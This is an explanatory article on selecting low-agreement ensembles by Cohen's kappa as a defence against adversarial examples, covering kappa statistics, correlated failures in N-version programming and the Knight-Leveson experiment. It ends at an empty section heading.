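# Ensemble diversity and Cohen's kappa: choosing models that disagree as a defence against adversarial attacks

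## Voting models, adversarial examples, and the argument for disagreement

In machine learning, an ensemble is a set of models that perform the same task and whose outputs are combined into one answer. An ensemble usually makes fewer mistakes than its members do alone, if those members make different mistakes. Security researchers have applied this reasoning to deliberate attacks. An attacker can alter a photograph so slightly that a person sees no change but an image classifier gets it wrong. If several models that often disagree vote on the photograph, a change designed to fool one of them might not affect the rest. One version of this defence selects sets of models with the lowest agreement as measured by Cohen's kappa, a statistic for how much two classifiers agree beyond what chance would produce.

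### Classifiers and votes

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, one label from a fixed list. Most of the experiments on kappa-chosen ensembles use neural networks and two public image collections: CIFAR-10, with 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, with 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. For each picture, the network computes a probability for every class and outputs the class with the highest probability. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Accuracy is the share of test pictures that the network labels correctly. A natural input is an unaltered test picture.

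*Deep Neural Network Ensembles against Deception* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2019) describes the common ways to combine the members of an ensemble. Under majority voting, the ensemble adopts the label that more than half of the members chose, and if no label has that much support, the result counts as an error. Under plurality voting, a label needs only more votes than any other. Averaging takes the mean of the members' probabilities, sometimes giving more weight to the more confident members. These rules can give different answers. Suppose two members narrowly prefer "cat" to "dog", at 0.51 against 0.49, while a third gives "dog" 0.95. Both voting rules choose "cat", but averaging chooses "dog", with a mean probability of 0.64. The difference matters under attack because a model that an attacker has fooled is often very confident in its wrong answer.

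Voting can reduce errors when the members of an ensemble make different mistakes. Suppose three members each err on 10% of inputs, independently of one another. The majority fails when at least two of them err. All three err with probability 0.1³ = 0.001, and exactly two err with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027, so the majority vote misses the correct label on 2.8% of inputs. Five such members would miss it on about 0.9%. Three identical copies of one model would still miss it on 10%, since they would all fail together.

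Averaging the members' probabilities can also reduce error. Each member's probability for a class is the true probability plus an error. If these errors have mean zero and are uncorrelated, the expected squared error of the average over N members is 1/N of the members' mean squared error. This result applies to errors in the probabilities, not to the share of wrong labels. Liu and colleagues cite it as the best case and add that it is unrealistic to expect it from networks that learned the same task. They aim to get as close to it as possible by choosing the members well.

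### Adversarial examples

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image x that a classifier f labelled correctly, picked a wrong label l, and searched for the smallest change r such that f(x + r) = l, with every pixel still in its permitted range. For every network and image they tried, they found an altered image that looked almost the same as the original but was misclassified. Random noise is far less damaging. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one of their classifiers still labelled 51% of images correctly under noise so heavy that the digits were hardly readable. Adversarial changes with roughly a sixteenth of that noise's standard deviation reduced accuracy to zero.

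What makes the search efficient is the gradient. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is a list with one entry for each pixel value, and each entry gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes when that value goes up. An attacker who can compute it knows which pixels to brighten and which to darken. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into an attack with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

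η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, θ the network's weights, x the image and y its correct label. The attack moves every pixel value by the same small amount ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. In the ImageNet demonstration, ε was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

Such small changes can do so much harm because the attack makes so many of them at once. If a unit in the network forms a weighted sum of n inputs, and the weights have average size m, the attack can shift that sum by ε × m × n without changing any input by more than ε. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so with ε = 0.007 and an average weight size of 0.01, the sum shifts by about 10.5. Later attacks refine the method, for example by taking many smaller steps and computing a new gradient at each one.

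The perturbation budget is the size of the permitted change, and it means little without the norm used to measure it. Wei and Liu (2020), in *Robust Deep Learning Ensemble against Deception*, use three norms. The L0 norm counts the pixels that differ between the two images, the L2 norm is the straight-line distance between them, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel. The fast gradient sign method has an L-infinity budget of ε. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong label the attacker chose. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack and budget, and it is hard to interpret unless both are stated.

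An adversarial example made for one model often fools another model too. This is called transfer, and the transfer rate is how often it happens. Szegedy and colleagues measured it between six small classifiers of handwritten digits and found rates from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair and the direction. Examples made for a network with two hidden layers of 200 units fooled a similar network with layers of 100 units 20.3% of the time, but the rate in the other direction was only 6.6%. Examples also transferred between networks trained on separate halves of the training data.

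In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this knowledge, so a common approach is to build a substitute model, craft adversarial examples against it, and rely on them transferring to the real model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, covers white-box evasion, black-box evasion and transferability in separate sections of its taxonomy of attacks.

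An attacker may know a model without knowing what protects it. The target model is the one that the attacker crafts inputs against and that the ensemble is meant to protect. Wei and Liu test their defence mainly against an attacker who has full white-box access to the target model but doesn't know the other members of the ensemble. An adaptive attack takes the defence into account and aims at the whole defended system. Liu and colleagues describe much the same thing as a white-box "online" attack, in which the attacker knows the defence and generates examples against the target and its ensemble together.

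### From fewer mistakes to fewer successful attacks

Soon after adversarial examples were discovered, researchers hoped that several models together might resist them. Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether averaging networks would cancel out their individual errors. They trained twelve networks on MNIST that differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the order of the training data, among other things. When the attack targeted the whole ensemble, with ε = 0.25, the ensemble's error rate was 91.1%, and it was still 87.9% when the attack targeted a single member. But the twelve networks were not chosen for their differences, and a defender might do better by choosing members that disagree.

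Ling Liu, Wenqi Wei and their colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology took up that possibility for deep networks in three papers from 2019 and 2020. Their procedure begins with a pool of trained models whose accuracy on natural inputs is comparable to the target's. The models should differ in architecture or training settings, and many are available ready-made from public collections. The defender computes kappa for each pair of models and averages it over all the pairs in each candidate ensemble to get a diversity score, where a lower score means a more diverse ensemble. The defender then ranks the ensembles by score, discards those with high scores, and uses one of the rest, always with the target model among its members. Liu, Wei and their colleagues hope the members will be accurate and seldom fail together, which they call failure independence.

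Laid out step by step, the case for this procedure rests on four premises:

1. Low kappa means that the members err on different inputs.
2. The vote is therefore right where one member errs, because the other members outvote it.
3. Members that err on different natural inputs also have different weaknesses under attack, so that an adversarial example which fools one of them will not fool the others.
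4. The attacker crafts the adversarial example against one model and not against the ensemble.

The vote under attack differs from the vote on natural inputs because a successful attack on the target guarantees that one member is wrong. In an ensemble of three, the majority is then right only if both other members are right. If the example transfers to each of them 10% of the time, independently, this happens with probability 0.9² = 0.81. In an ensemble of five, at least three of the four remaining members must be right, which happens with probability 0.9⁴ + 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³, or about 0.95. The ensemble can therefore correct most of the errors if transfer is rare and independent across members. Choosing models by kappa is meant to produce ensembles that meet both conditions.

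Wei and Liu argue that models that often disagree on ordinary photographs tend to have very different gradients, so an adversarial change that raises the target model's loss need not raise the loss of the others. Liu and colleagues argue that if the members of an ensemble disagree a great deal and their errors are only weakly correlated, their losses are unlikely to rise together under the same perturbation. Both groups add that when one example does fool two models, the models often choose different wrong labels. That would split the wrong votes and help the correct label win a plurality. It would also give the defender a sign that something is wrong with the input, and later versions of the defence use this sign to flag suspicious inputs instead of labelling them.

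On ImageNet, Liu and colleagues reported that their best kappa-chosen ensemble averaged 95.1% accuracy under twelve attacks, compared with 3.4% for the undefended target. In *Cross-Layer Strategic Ensemble Defense Against Adversarial Examples*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2019) combined the voting models with filters and rotations that clean the image first. They claimed an average defence success rate of 96.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 73.3% for the best of three rival defences. Defence success is a more generous measure than robust accuracy because it counts an attack as defeated if the ensemble either recovers the correct label or merely flags the input as suspect.

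*ATHENA* (2020) explores a similar idea, comparing the diversity of ensembles with their error rates under various attacks. The ensembles have 2 to 14 members, drawn at random from a library of 22 "weak defences". The paper recommends using diversity metrics to guide the search for effective ensembles, but leaves a comprehensive study to future work.

Liu and colleagues at Georgia Tech say their results hold for an adversary who does not know the ensemble's strategy, structure or parameters. They write that if the attacker does know the ensemble and its membership is fixed, the protected system "is just another target model", and existing attacks remain effective against it. They propose keeping a pool of low-kappa ensembles and picking one at random for each query, so that the attacker cannot tell in advance which models will vote.

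## What Cohen's kappa measures between two classifiers

Jacob Cohen, a psychologist at New York University, proposed kappa in 1960 to measure how well two people agree when they sort the same cases into categories. Earlier studies had mostly reported the share of cases on which both people gave the same answer. But some of that agreement happens by chance, as Banerjee et al. (1999) explain in *Beyond kappa*. *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a text on medical statistics, gives the example of doctors judging whether caesarean sections had been appropriate. If two doctors judged at random but each answered "appropriate" 80% of the time, they would still agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases.

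Kappa subtracts this chance agreement and rescales what is left:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement, the share of cases on which the two raters agree. Pₑ is the chance agreement, the share on which they would agree if they chose independently but each used the categories as often as before. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative for anything less than chance. The two doctors who judge at random would score 0, even though they agree on 68% of cases.

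For an ensemble, the raters are classifiers and the cases are test inputs. *A Bound on Kappa-Error Diagrams for Analysis of Classifier Ensembles* (Kuncheva, 2013) distinguishes two meanings of agreement. Label kappa measures whether two classifiers output the same class label. Correctness kappa measures whether they get the same inputs right and the same inputs wrong, whatever labels they give.

### Two versions, two very different numbers

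Correctness kappa needs only four counts. N11 is the number of inputs that both models get right, N10 the number that only the first gets right, N01 the number that only the second gets right, and N00 the number that both get wrong. In these terms, Cohen's definition becomes:

κ = 2(N11·N00 − N10·N01) / [(N11 + N10)(N10 + N00) + (N11 + N01)(N01 + N00)]

Two invented classifiers label 1,000 inputs, with N11 = 830, N10 = N01 = 70 and N00 = 30. (This and the other numerical examples below are illustrative calculations, not published results.) Each model is right on 900 inputs, an accuracy of 90%. They are both right or both wrong on 860 inputs, so the observed agreement is 0.86. The chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and correctness kappa is therefore (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.04 / 0.18 = 0.222.

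The formula for kappa varies in the literature on ensembles. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, give the denominator as (N11 + N10)(N01 + N00) + (N11 + N01)(N10 + N00), and Liu and colleagues at Georgia Tech repeat it. This version multiplies the number of correct answers from each model by the number of its own errors, whereas Cohen's definition uses the number of the other model's errors. The two versions give the same value if the models are equally accurate. Otherwise, Kuncheva and Whitaker's version gives a value slightly further from zero, by about 4% for models with accuracies of 90% and 80%. Kuncheva's later paper uses the denominator that follows from Cohen's definition.

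Label kappa treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Its chance agreement is the sum, over all classes, of the share of inputs that the first model puts in the class times the share that the second model puts there. If each model spreads its labels evenly over ten classes, this comes to 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1. The invented pair gives the same label on the 830 inputs that both get right, and perhaps on some of the 30 that both get wrong. Label kappa is (0.83 − 0.1) / 0.9 = 0.81 if they agree on none of those 30, and 0.84 if they agree on all of them.

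So the same two models score 0.22 on one version and more than 0.8 on the other, because the two versions define chance agreement differently. For label kappa, it is the agreement expected from two models that pick labels without regard to the picture. Any two good classifiers agree far more often than that because both are usually right. With ten balanced classes, two models that are 90% accurate and err independently have a label kappa of about 0.79. If they never err on the same input, it is still 0.78. At 70% accuracy, independent errors give about 0.44. A low label kappa may therefore mainly reflect low accuracy, which is why a later version for language models sets the chance level from the models' accuracy.

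Label kappa is still useful because a defender can compute it without knowing the correct labels. It also depends on whether two models that are both wrong give the same wrong answer, which can decide a plurality vote.

It is not entirely clear which version of kappa the ensemble defence uses. Liu and colleagues describe kappa as a comparison of class labels, and the amount of computation they state grows with the square of the number of classes, as it would for a full table of labels against labels. But the formula they print contains the four correctness counts. The same score means very different things in the two versions. A correctness kappa of 0.5 between two accurate models means that they share a large part of their errors, while a label kappa of 0.5 with ten balanced classes means that their average accuracy cannot be above 77.5%. Below, "kappa" alone means correctness kappa, because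 the argument for the defence is about errors.

### How accuracy changes the score

Readers might expect the most diverse pair possible to score 0, but 0 means only that the errors are independent. The exact meaning of the other values is easiest to see for two models with the same error rate e. Cohen's definition then implies:

P(second model wrong, given that the first is wrong) = e + κ(1 − e)

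If kappa is 0, the second model errs at its usual rate e whether or not the first does, and if kappa is 1, it errs whenever the first does. For the invented pair, the formula gives 0.1 + 0.222 × 0.9 = 0.3. This matches the counts, since the second model is wrong on 30 of the 100 inputs that the first gets wrong. Although a kappa of 0.22 looks low, these models share three times as many errors as independent models would.

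Since a probability can't be negative, the same formula implies that kappa cannot be lower than −e / (1 − e) for error rates up to one half. Kuncheva derives this limit in the equivalent form 1 − 1/(1 − e). The minimum is −0.11 at 90% accuracy, −0.05 at 95%, and −0.01 at 99%. A kappa of −1 is possible only if both models are right exactly half the time. To reach the minimum, two models need equal error rates and no shared mistakes, and Kuncheva thinks real data are unlikely to produce such a pair. In her experiments with 31 data sets and five ways of building ensembles, the pairs' kappas were usually far above the minimum.

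The kappa for a given amount of disagreement also depends on the models' accuracy. If two models have the same error rate e, and D is the share of inputs that exactly one of them gets right, then κ = 1 − D / [2e(1 − e)]. With D fixed at 14%, two models with 93% accuracy have a kappa of −0.08, the lowest possible at that accuracy. Kappa is 0.22 at 90% accuracy, 0.56 at 80% and 0.67 at 70%.

A ranking by kappa can therefore be misleading if the candidates differ in accuracy. Two models that are 70% accurate and err independently have a kappa of 0, so they rank as more diverse than the invented pair, whose kappa is 0.22. But they are wrong together on 9% of inputs, compared with 3% for the invented pair. The Georgia Tech procedure reduces this problem by admitting only models whose accuracy is comparable to the target's.

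The choice of test inputs can have the same effect as a change in accuracy. *Promoting High Diversity Ensemble Learning with EnsembleBench* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool for choosing ensembles that computes diversity scores on "negative samples", which it draws from the members' errors. If we keep only the 170 inputs that at least one model in the invented pair gets wrong, N11 falls to 0, the other three counts stay the same, and kappa drops from 0.22 to −0.70, even though the models have not changed. Kappa values are therefore comparable only if they come from the same kind of sample. The same caution applies to the group's later "focal" diversity metrics, which start from the errors of one member at a time.

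### The kappa paradoxes

Medical statisticians encountered these effects long before anyone applied kappa to neural networks. Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990) made two of them well known as the paradoxes of kappa in *High agreement but low Kappa*, though Xie (2013) traces criticism of the statistic back to 1979. Both paradoxes concern the marginals, the overall shares of cases that each rater puts in each category. For correctness kappa, the marginals are the two models' accuracies and error rates.

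Kappa can be low even when agreement is high, if both raters use one category most of the time. This is the case for good classifiers when each prediction is scored as right or wrong, because nearly all their predictions are right. Suppose two models with 99% accuracy are both right on 981 of 1,000 inputs, both wrong on one, and split on the other 18. They agree on 98.2% of inputs, but their kappa is 0.09.

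The other paradox is that, at the same level of agreement, raters can have a higher kappa when their marginals differ than when they match. In the invented pair, the 140 inputs that only one model gets right split 70 and 70. If they split 120 and 20 instead, with the other counts unchanged, the models would have accuracies of 95% and 85% and would agree just as often, but kappa would rise from 0.222 to 0.243.

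Statisticians have proposed several remedies. Cicchetti and Feinstein suggested separate figures for agreement on positive decisions and agreement on negative decisions. For the invented pair, agreement on correct answers is 2 × 830 / (2 × 830 + 140) = 0.92, and agreement on errors is 2 × 30 / (2 × 30 + 140) = 0.30. Byrt, Bishop and Carlin proposed an adjusted kappa that, with two categories, equals 2Pₒ − 1, or 0.72 here. *Computing inter‐rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008) introduced AC1, a coefficient that estimates chance agreement differently and comes to 0.83 for the same pair.

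Most of these remedies would make kappa less useful for choosing an ensemble. The adjusted kappa depends only on raw agreement, so it gives the two 99% accurate models a score of 0.96, as if they were near copies. But they agree so often because both are usually right, and they share only one of the ten errors that each makes. Shared errors are what matter to a defender, and the low kappa better reflects how few there are. Reporting agreement on errors separately is the more useful suggestion, because for equally accurate models it is exactly the chance that one errs when the other does. The paradox of unequal marginals is a real problem, but a small one when the accuracies are close.

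### How precise an estimate is

Accurate models make few errors, and correctness kappa depends heavily on how many of those few coincide. The estimate can therefore be quite imprecise, even on a test set that seems large. Cohen's 1960 paper included a formula for the standard error, √[Pₒ(1 − Pₒ) / (N(1 − Pₑ)²)], where N is the number of inputs. For the invented pair it gives 0.06. Nine years later, Cohen himself was one of three statisticians who withdrew it. Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt (1969), in *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa*, showed that the formula rested on contradictory assumptions and seemed to overstate the error. Their replacement for the variance, which is the square of the standard error, is:

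Var(κ) = {Σᵢ pᵢᵢ[(1 − Pₑ) − (rᵢ + cᵢ)(1 − Pₒ)]² + (1 − Pₒ)² Σᵢ≠ⱼ pᵢⱼ(cᵢ + rⱼ)² − (PₒPₑ − 2Pₑ + Pₒ)²} / [N(1 − Pₑ)⁴]

Here pᵢⱼ is the share of inputs in row i and column j of the table, and rᵢ and cᵢ are the totals of row i and column i. For the invented pair, the three terms in the numerator are 0.0050, 0.0027 and 0.0056, and the standard error is 0.045.

| Inputs | Standard error, 1960 formula | Standard error, 1969 formula | Approximate 95% interval around 0.222 (1969 formula) |
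|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.14 | −0.06 to 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.045 | 0.13 to 0.31 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.014 | 0.19 to 0.25 |

A sample of 100 inputs is too small to distinguish this pair from one with independent errors, but 1,000 is enough. Even with 1,000, a ranking that depends on differences of a few hundredths would be mostly noise if each pair had its own test inputs. Defenders usually test all the candidates on the same inputs, which makes the differences between them more precise than the separate standard errors suggest. They can estimate that precision by resampling the test set many times and repeating the ranking each time. These intervals cover only the random variation from sampling natural inputs, so they don't show how kappa would change on adversarial examples.

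### Other measures of disagreement

Kuncheva and Whitaker compare kappa with several other statistics that use the same four counts. The disagreement rate is (N10 + N01) / N, the share of inputs that exactly one of the models gets right. The double-fault rate is N00 / N, the share that both get wrong. The correlation treats each model's results as a list of ones and zeros:

ρ = (N11·N00 − N10·N01) / √[(N11 + N10)(N01 + N00)(N11 + N01)(N10 + N00)]

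Yule's Q, which dates from 1900, has the same numerator and a simpler denominator:

Q = (N11·N00 − N10·N01) / (N11·N00 + N10·N01)

The table below applies these measures to the invented pair and four others, each tested on 1,000 inputs.

| Pair | N11, N10, N01, N00 | Kappa | Correlation | Q | Disagreement | Double fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented pair, both 90% accurate | 830, 70, 70, 30 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.671 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
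| Independent errors, both 90% | 810, 90, 90, 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| No shared errors, both 90% | 800, 100, 100, 0 | −0.111 | −0.111 | −1 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Same disagreement as the invented pair, both 70% | 630, 70, 70, 230 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.935 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| One model 95%, the other 75%, all of the better model's errors shared | 750, 200, 0, 50 | 0.273 | 0.397 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The correlation equals kappa when the models are equally accurate, so it adds no information in that case. The disagreement rate is the easiest to interpret, but it can't exceed twice the error rate, so very accurate models always look similar. The double-fault rate is the share of inputs that both models get wrong, where neither could correct the other. Kappa expresses this overlap only relative to chance. However, the double-fault rate also falls whenever the models become more accurate, and Kuncheva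 and Whitaker warn against diversity measures that are just a substitute for estimating the ensemble's accuracy.

Q is most useful when accuracies are unequal or very high. In the last row of the table, the weaker model is wrong on every input that the stronger one gets wrong, so it can never correct the stronger model's mistakes. Q is at its maximum of 1, but kappa is only 0.27, because two models with accuracies of 95% and 75% must disagree on at least 20% of inputs, which keeps kappa low. A defender relying on kappa alone could mistake the pair for a fairly diverse one. For the two 99% accurate models described earlier, Q is 0.85 because each is ten times as likely as usual to err when the other does, but kappa is only 0.09.

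The drawback of Q is that a few inputs can change it greatly. If two models with 90% accuracy share none of their errors, Q is −1. If they share five errors in 1,000 inputs, it is −0.38, and if they share ten, it is 0. Over the same range, kappa rises only from −0.11 to 0.

### From pairs to a whole ensemble

All of these statistics compare two models at a time. For a larger ensemble, the Georgia Tech diversity score is the average pairwise kappa, taken over all S(S − 1)/2 pairs of its S members. Scoring many ensembles this way takes little computation. Wu and colleagues count 1,013 possible ensembles of two or more members in a pool of ten models, and the kappas of the pool's 45 pairs are enough to score them all.

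Other measures treat the members as a group from the start. Fleiss' kappa uses the average disagreement over all pairs, D̄, and the members' average accuracy, p̄:

κ = 1 − D̄ / [2p̄(1 − p̄)]

Kuncheva and Whitaker note that Fleiss' kappa is not the mean of the pairwise kappas. The two are equal when all the members have the same accuracy and differ otherwise. For the pair with accuracies of 95% and 85%, Fleiss' kappa is 0.222 and Cohen's is 0.243. Fleiss' kappa does not depend on how the errors are divided between the two models, so it avoids the paradox of unequal marginals.

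The entropy measure is based on how evenly the members split between right and wrong on each input. It takes the number of members that are right or the number that are wrong, whichever is smaller, divides this by the largest value it could have, and averages over the inputs. A unanimous result counts as 0 and the most even split counts as 1. In an ensemble of five, a split of four to one counts as 0.5. With three members, every split is two to one, and the entropy measure is 1.5 times the average disagreement rate. With five or more, it also depends on how close the splits are, which average pairwise kappa does not show separately.

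However, the entropy measure does not distinguish a correct majority from an incorrect one. Kuncheva and Whitaker give the example of three classifiers, two of which are always right while the third is always wrong. Entropy is 1, its maximum, and the majority is always right. If one of the two good classifiers becomes a copy of the bad one, entropy is still 1, but the majority is now always wrong. Cohen's kappa does no better. It is 0 for a model that is always right and one that is always wrong, and it is undefined for two models that are both always right, because the formula divides zero by zero.

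Averaging kappa over pairs also hides which models are alike. Suppose three models are each 90% accurate. Two are almost copies, with a kappa of 0.9, and the third errs independently of both. The average kappa is 0.3, which suggests a fairly diverse ensemble. But the two near-copies decide almost every vote, so the majority is wrong on 9.3% of inputs, only slightly better than the 10% for a single model.

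Even if every pair has the same kappa, the average doesn't show whether the pairs' shared errors fall on the same inputs. Suppose three models each have 90% accuracy, and each pair has the same counts as the invented pair: 830, 70, 70 and 30. The average pairwise kappa is 0.222. The 30 shared errors might be on the same inputs for all three pairs, in which case the majority is wrong on 3% of inputs. Or they could be on different inputs for each pair, so that all three models never fail at once, but two fail together on 90 inputs and the majority is wrong on 9%. Nine of the ten measures that Kuncheva and Whitaker compare, including kappa and entropy, are the same for both ensembles. The exception is coincident failure diversity, which is calculated only from inputs where at least one member fails and is higher when fewer members fail together. It is 0.88 for the ensemble with 3% error and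 0.79 for the one with 9%.

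## Whether low kappa makes the vote more accurate

The case for choosing ensemble members by kappa depends first on the claims that models with low kappa err on different natural inputs and that their vote is therefore right. Two models of similar accuracy do share few errors when their kappa is low. But a useful vote needs at least three models, and pairwise kappas do not determine how three models err together.

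### What a pairwise score leaves open

Suppose three members each err on a share e of inputs. Let q be the share that any two of them get wrong together, the same for every pair, and let t be the share that all three get wrong. The majority fails when at least two members are wrong. Adding up the three pairs gives 3q, but this counts every input that defeats all three members three times instead of once. Removing the two extra counts gives:

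majority error = 3q − 2t

Kappa determines q, because q = e² + κe(1 − e), but t can still vary. It can be as high as q, if every error shared by two members is shared by all three. Its lower limit is zero or 2q − e, whichever is larger, because when 2q exceeds e, a member's overlaps with the other two must partly coincide. The table shows these limits for members with 10% error (own calculation).

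| Kappa of every pair | Joint error of a pair (q) | Lowest possible majority error | Highest possible majority error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 1.9% | 5.7% |
| 0.222 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 3.7% | 11.1% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 5.5% | 14.5% |

The two ensembles described earlier lie at opposite ends of the error range at a kappa of 0.222. The ranges in neighbouring rows overlap, so an ensemble with a kappa of 0.1 can be wrong on 5.7% of inputs while one with a kappa of 0.3 is wrong on 3.7%. When all members are equally accurate, kappa determines which of two such ensembles votes more accurately only if the joint error of one is at least three times that of the other.

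A low enough kappa guarantees that a majority vote of three models is more accurate than a single member. The guarantee holds if each model shares less than a third of its errors with each of the others, however the errors are otherwise arranged. If each model has a 10% error rate, kappa must be below about 0.26. Above that level, the vote can be less accurate than any of its members.

For a given q, the vote also gets more accurate as t rises, because errors that two members share fall on fewer inputs when the third member shares them too.

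### Why separately built systems fail together

Software engineers studied this problem long before anyone ranked neural networks by kappa. In N-version programming, several teams independently write the same program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and a vote decides the output. Engineers hope that versions written separately will fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that this is unlikely even if the teams never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others no matter who writes the program.

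Their model starts from the whole population of programmers who might have written the program. For each input x, θ(x) is the proportion of that population whose programs would fail on x. The average of θ over all inputs, weighted by how often each one occurs, is the failure rate p of a randomly chosen program. Two programs chosen independently both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so their average joint failure rate is:

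P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

Independent failures would give only p². The extra term is the variance of difficulty across inputs, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time. But the probability that both land tails is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, more than the 0.25 expected if the coins were independent.

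In this model, the average joint failure rate of two programs corresponds to a correctness kappa of Var(θ) / [p(1 − p)], so kappa reflects how unevenly difficulty is spread over the inputs. The formula uses an average over random choices of programs, and a particular pair can share fewer errors than average, or none. A defender who searches a pool for the lowest kappa is looking for such a pair.

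The model applies to classifiers if θ(x) is the share of all the networks a training procedure might produce that would mislabel picture x. Suppose 90% of pictures are easy, with θ = 0.05, and 10% are hard, with θ = 0.55. Each network is wrong on 10% of pictures on average, and the expected kappa is 0.25. A majority vote of three networks is wrong on 6.4% of pictures, compared with 2.8% if their errors were independent. The error is 6.0% with five networks and 6.1% with seven. It approaches 10% as the ensemble grows further, because most networks mislabel the hard pictures and a large enough vote will almost always mislabel them too (own calculation).

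Eckhardt and Lee also found cases in which adding versions makes the vote worse. Voting is, on average, at least as accurate as using a single version if no input makes more than half of the programs in the population fail, but the gain may be far smaller than if the programs failed independently. In one hypothetical example, about 99% of inputs never cause a failure, no input makes more than 10% of programs fail, and the average failure rate is about 2 in 10,000. Five versions reduce this rate by a factor of about 100, whereas independent failures would give a factor of more than 100,000. Getting below one failure in a billion would take 17 versions, instead of the five needed if failures were independent.

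Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions developed by different methods and concluded that this diversity makes simultaneous failures less likely. If θ_A and θ_B are the difficulties under two methods, the same reasoning as before gives a joint failure rate of p_A·p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B). The covariance can be zero or negative if inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. This is probably the best theoretical argument for mixing network architectures in an ensemble, but it depends on different pictures being hard for different architectures.

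### The Knight-Leveson experiment

The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, write the same program without discussing it with each other. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the screening would not filter out faults the versions had in common. All 27 then ran on one million random inputs. A version failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 output values differed from those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

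Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Knight and Leveson's test statistic, z = 100.51, implies that independent failures would have produced about 126 inputs on which two or more programs failed. They rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

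Their published counts are also enough to calculate kappa for individual pairs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on those 323 and 613 others. The correctness kappa for this pair is 0.51, even though the two programmers were on opposite sides of the country. About half of the faults found in the experiment involved more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This makes no difference with exact arithmetic, but with limited precision it sometimes gave the wrong answer.

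Algirdas Avizienis, one of the originators of N-version programming, and several of his former students strongly objected to the result. They argued that the experiment's student programmers had worked too casually, that the problem was too small and the testing inadequate, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes a development process with explicit diversity requirements, communication protocols and rules for isolating the teams.

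In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the critics' own studies had reported how many faults were identical but, as far as their publications showed, had not tested whether failures were independent. This matters because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson also cited a NASA experiment with 20 programs, developed by a method close to the one the critics recommended, which had also rejected the hypothesis that failures were independent. Their reply is partisan, but they seem to be right that a claim about joint failures needs data on joint failures.

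Another objection came from Mark Joseph, one of the former students, who argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if a majority of versions fail in the same way. If the versions give different wrong outputs, the system can at least detect the failure. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which produces no answer when one is needed has still failed. Much the same disagreement arises for classifiers in the choice between robust accuracy and defence success.

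Voting still helped. Across the 27 programs, the average failure rate was 0.0007 for one version and 0.00004 for a vote among three, an improvement of about 17 times. Had the failures been independent, the individual failure rates imply that the rate for three would have been about one in a million (own calculation), roughly forty times lower than the actual rate.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI coding agents. They combined five agent systems, 23 language models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the screening. In one million tests, two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. In 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems, both programs failed at least once, and in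 87 of these pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of these programs computed the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them.

Voting also helped here. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three and found an average of 131 failures, compared with 387 for single programs. Much of the improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for a single program would be about 173 (own calculation). Voting could do little about faults that many programs shared, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs. Defenders therefore have reason to measure how often their models fail together, as the kappa procedure does, rather than assume that models with different origins will fail on different inputs.

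### Choosing by kappa on natural inputs

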